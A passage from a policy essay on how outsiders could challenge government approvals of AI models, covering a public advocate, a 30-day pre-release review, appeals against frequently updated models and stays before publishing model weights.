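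**Public advocate.** An official advocate can review confidential evidence that the public cannot see. California's Public Advocates Office represents utility customers before the commission that approved Waymo's fares, and the office can require companies to hand over information. For AI, such an office could read the developer's internal tests, hire experts to repeat them and object without revealing trade secrets or dangerous details. It could also speak for people who don't know that a system affects them, such as rejected job applicants.

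The advocate's main weakness is that it is a single office, so a company that wants to evade the rules would have only one more body to win over. A government could also appoint a friendly head or cut the budget. Or the advocate might object too often, because people would blame it for missing a disaster but hardly notice if it delayed a useful product. Publishing its objections and later comparing them with incidents would help reveal either problem. Private groups should keep their own right to appeal in case the advocate stays silent. Federal judges might also refuse to hear a suit between two federal offices, so the advocate would need a specialist panel to hear its appeals.

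### Thirty days before release

The US framework for frontier models leaves very little time for third-party challenges before release, because it gives the government access to a model for only up to 30 days beforehand, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). None of the five designs currently applies to the framework because it is voluntary and unpublished.

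If Congress turned the review into a formal approval, an open comment period would take at least a third of the month, and the public would be commenting on a model it could not use. A dispute about who may join as a party could easily take longer than the whole review. Registering organisations once a year would solve part of this. Their experts could receive the test results in the first week and file objections by the end of the second, leaving the regulator two weeks to answer them.

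The public advocate is best suited to the review period, because it does not need to be admitted as a party and could prepare before the application arrives. It could agree in advance with each developer on how to share files and which tests to repeat. The regulator would also need power to extend the review if the developer submitted incomplete results, because a developer could otherwise withhold the most troubling evidence until the 28th day.

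People without access to the model could contribute earlier, by commenting on the tests that the regulator applies to all models. San Francisco's experience shows the danger of this approach, because the regulator refused to reopen a policy it had settled before the city had evidence. The law should therefore let anyone reopen a general rule if they have evidence that did not exist when the rule was made.

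### Models that change after approval

The speed of a challenge matters much more for a model that its developer replaces after six months than for a service with a long-lived permit. The table shows how much of the harm a successful challenge could still prevent, assuming that harm occurs evenly over the life of the approval and that the system stays in use during the challenge.

| Time from approval to result | Model used for six months | Robotaxi permit lasting five years |
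|---|---|---|
| 38 weeks, the average Irish judicial review | None | 85% |
| 20 weeks, an Irish planning appeal with four weeks to file | 23% | 92% |
| 8 weeks, the specialist appeal above | 69% | 97% |

If the developer withdraws a model during an appeal, a specialist panel's rules could let the appeal continue against a successor that has the disputed feature. The same should apply to complaints, because otherwise a developer could end an investigation by changing the version number.

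Frequent updates create the opposite problem of too many approvals to contest. If a developer changes a system every two weeks and opponents appeal each change, an eight-week procedure would leave four appeals running at once. The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices. Since 2022, US law has allowed it to authorise a plan for future software changes together with the device, so the maker can make those changes without a new application. Outsiders could contest such a plan once, and the regulator would require a new approval only for changes outside it.

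Deciding which changes are outside the plan is difficult. A minor update meant only to make a chatbot faster may alter how it answers people in a mental health crisis. The regulator could require the developer to rerun a fixed set of safety tests after every update and to seek a new approval if the results fell by more than an agreed amount. User complaints would help catch failures that the tests do not cover.

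### Weights that nobody can recall

The case for a short automatic stay is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them. An appeal after release could still stop the developer from offering the model, require a warning or influence the next approval.

In the earlier invented example, a month of delay costs $10 million and a defective approval causes $400 million of harm. A two-week stay on every release would then cost nearly $5 million per release. If 5 percent of releases were defective, the panel would have to detect about a quarter of them within the two weeks for the stay to be worthwhile. That would be hard for a panel seeing the model for the first time, but easier if the advocate had already studied it. If a defective approval caused $40 billion of harm, the panel would need to catch only about one defective release in 400.

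Regulators could also split the approval in two. The developer would first offer the model as a hosted service, which it can switch off, and three months later apply to publish the weights. Outsiders could then base their objections on how the model had behaved in use. The advocate would still have to test for rare abilities that ordinary use does not reveal.

A long stay would delay legitimate users such as researchers and small companies, who often want weights because they can run and modify the model without the developer's permission. The delay would prevent little harm if someone in another country had already published a model with the same abilities. Before granting a long stay, the panel would have to ask what the release would add to the models that anyone can already download.
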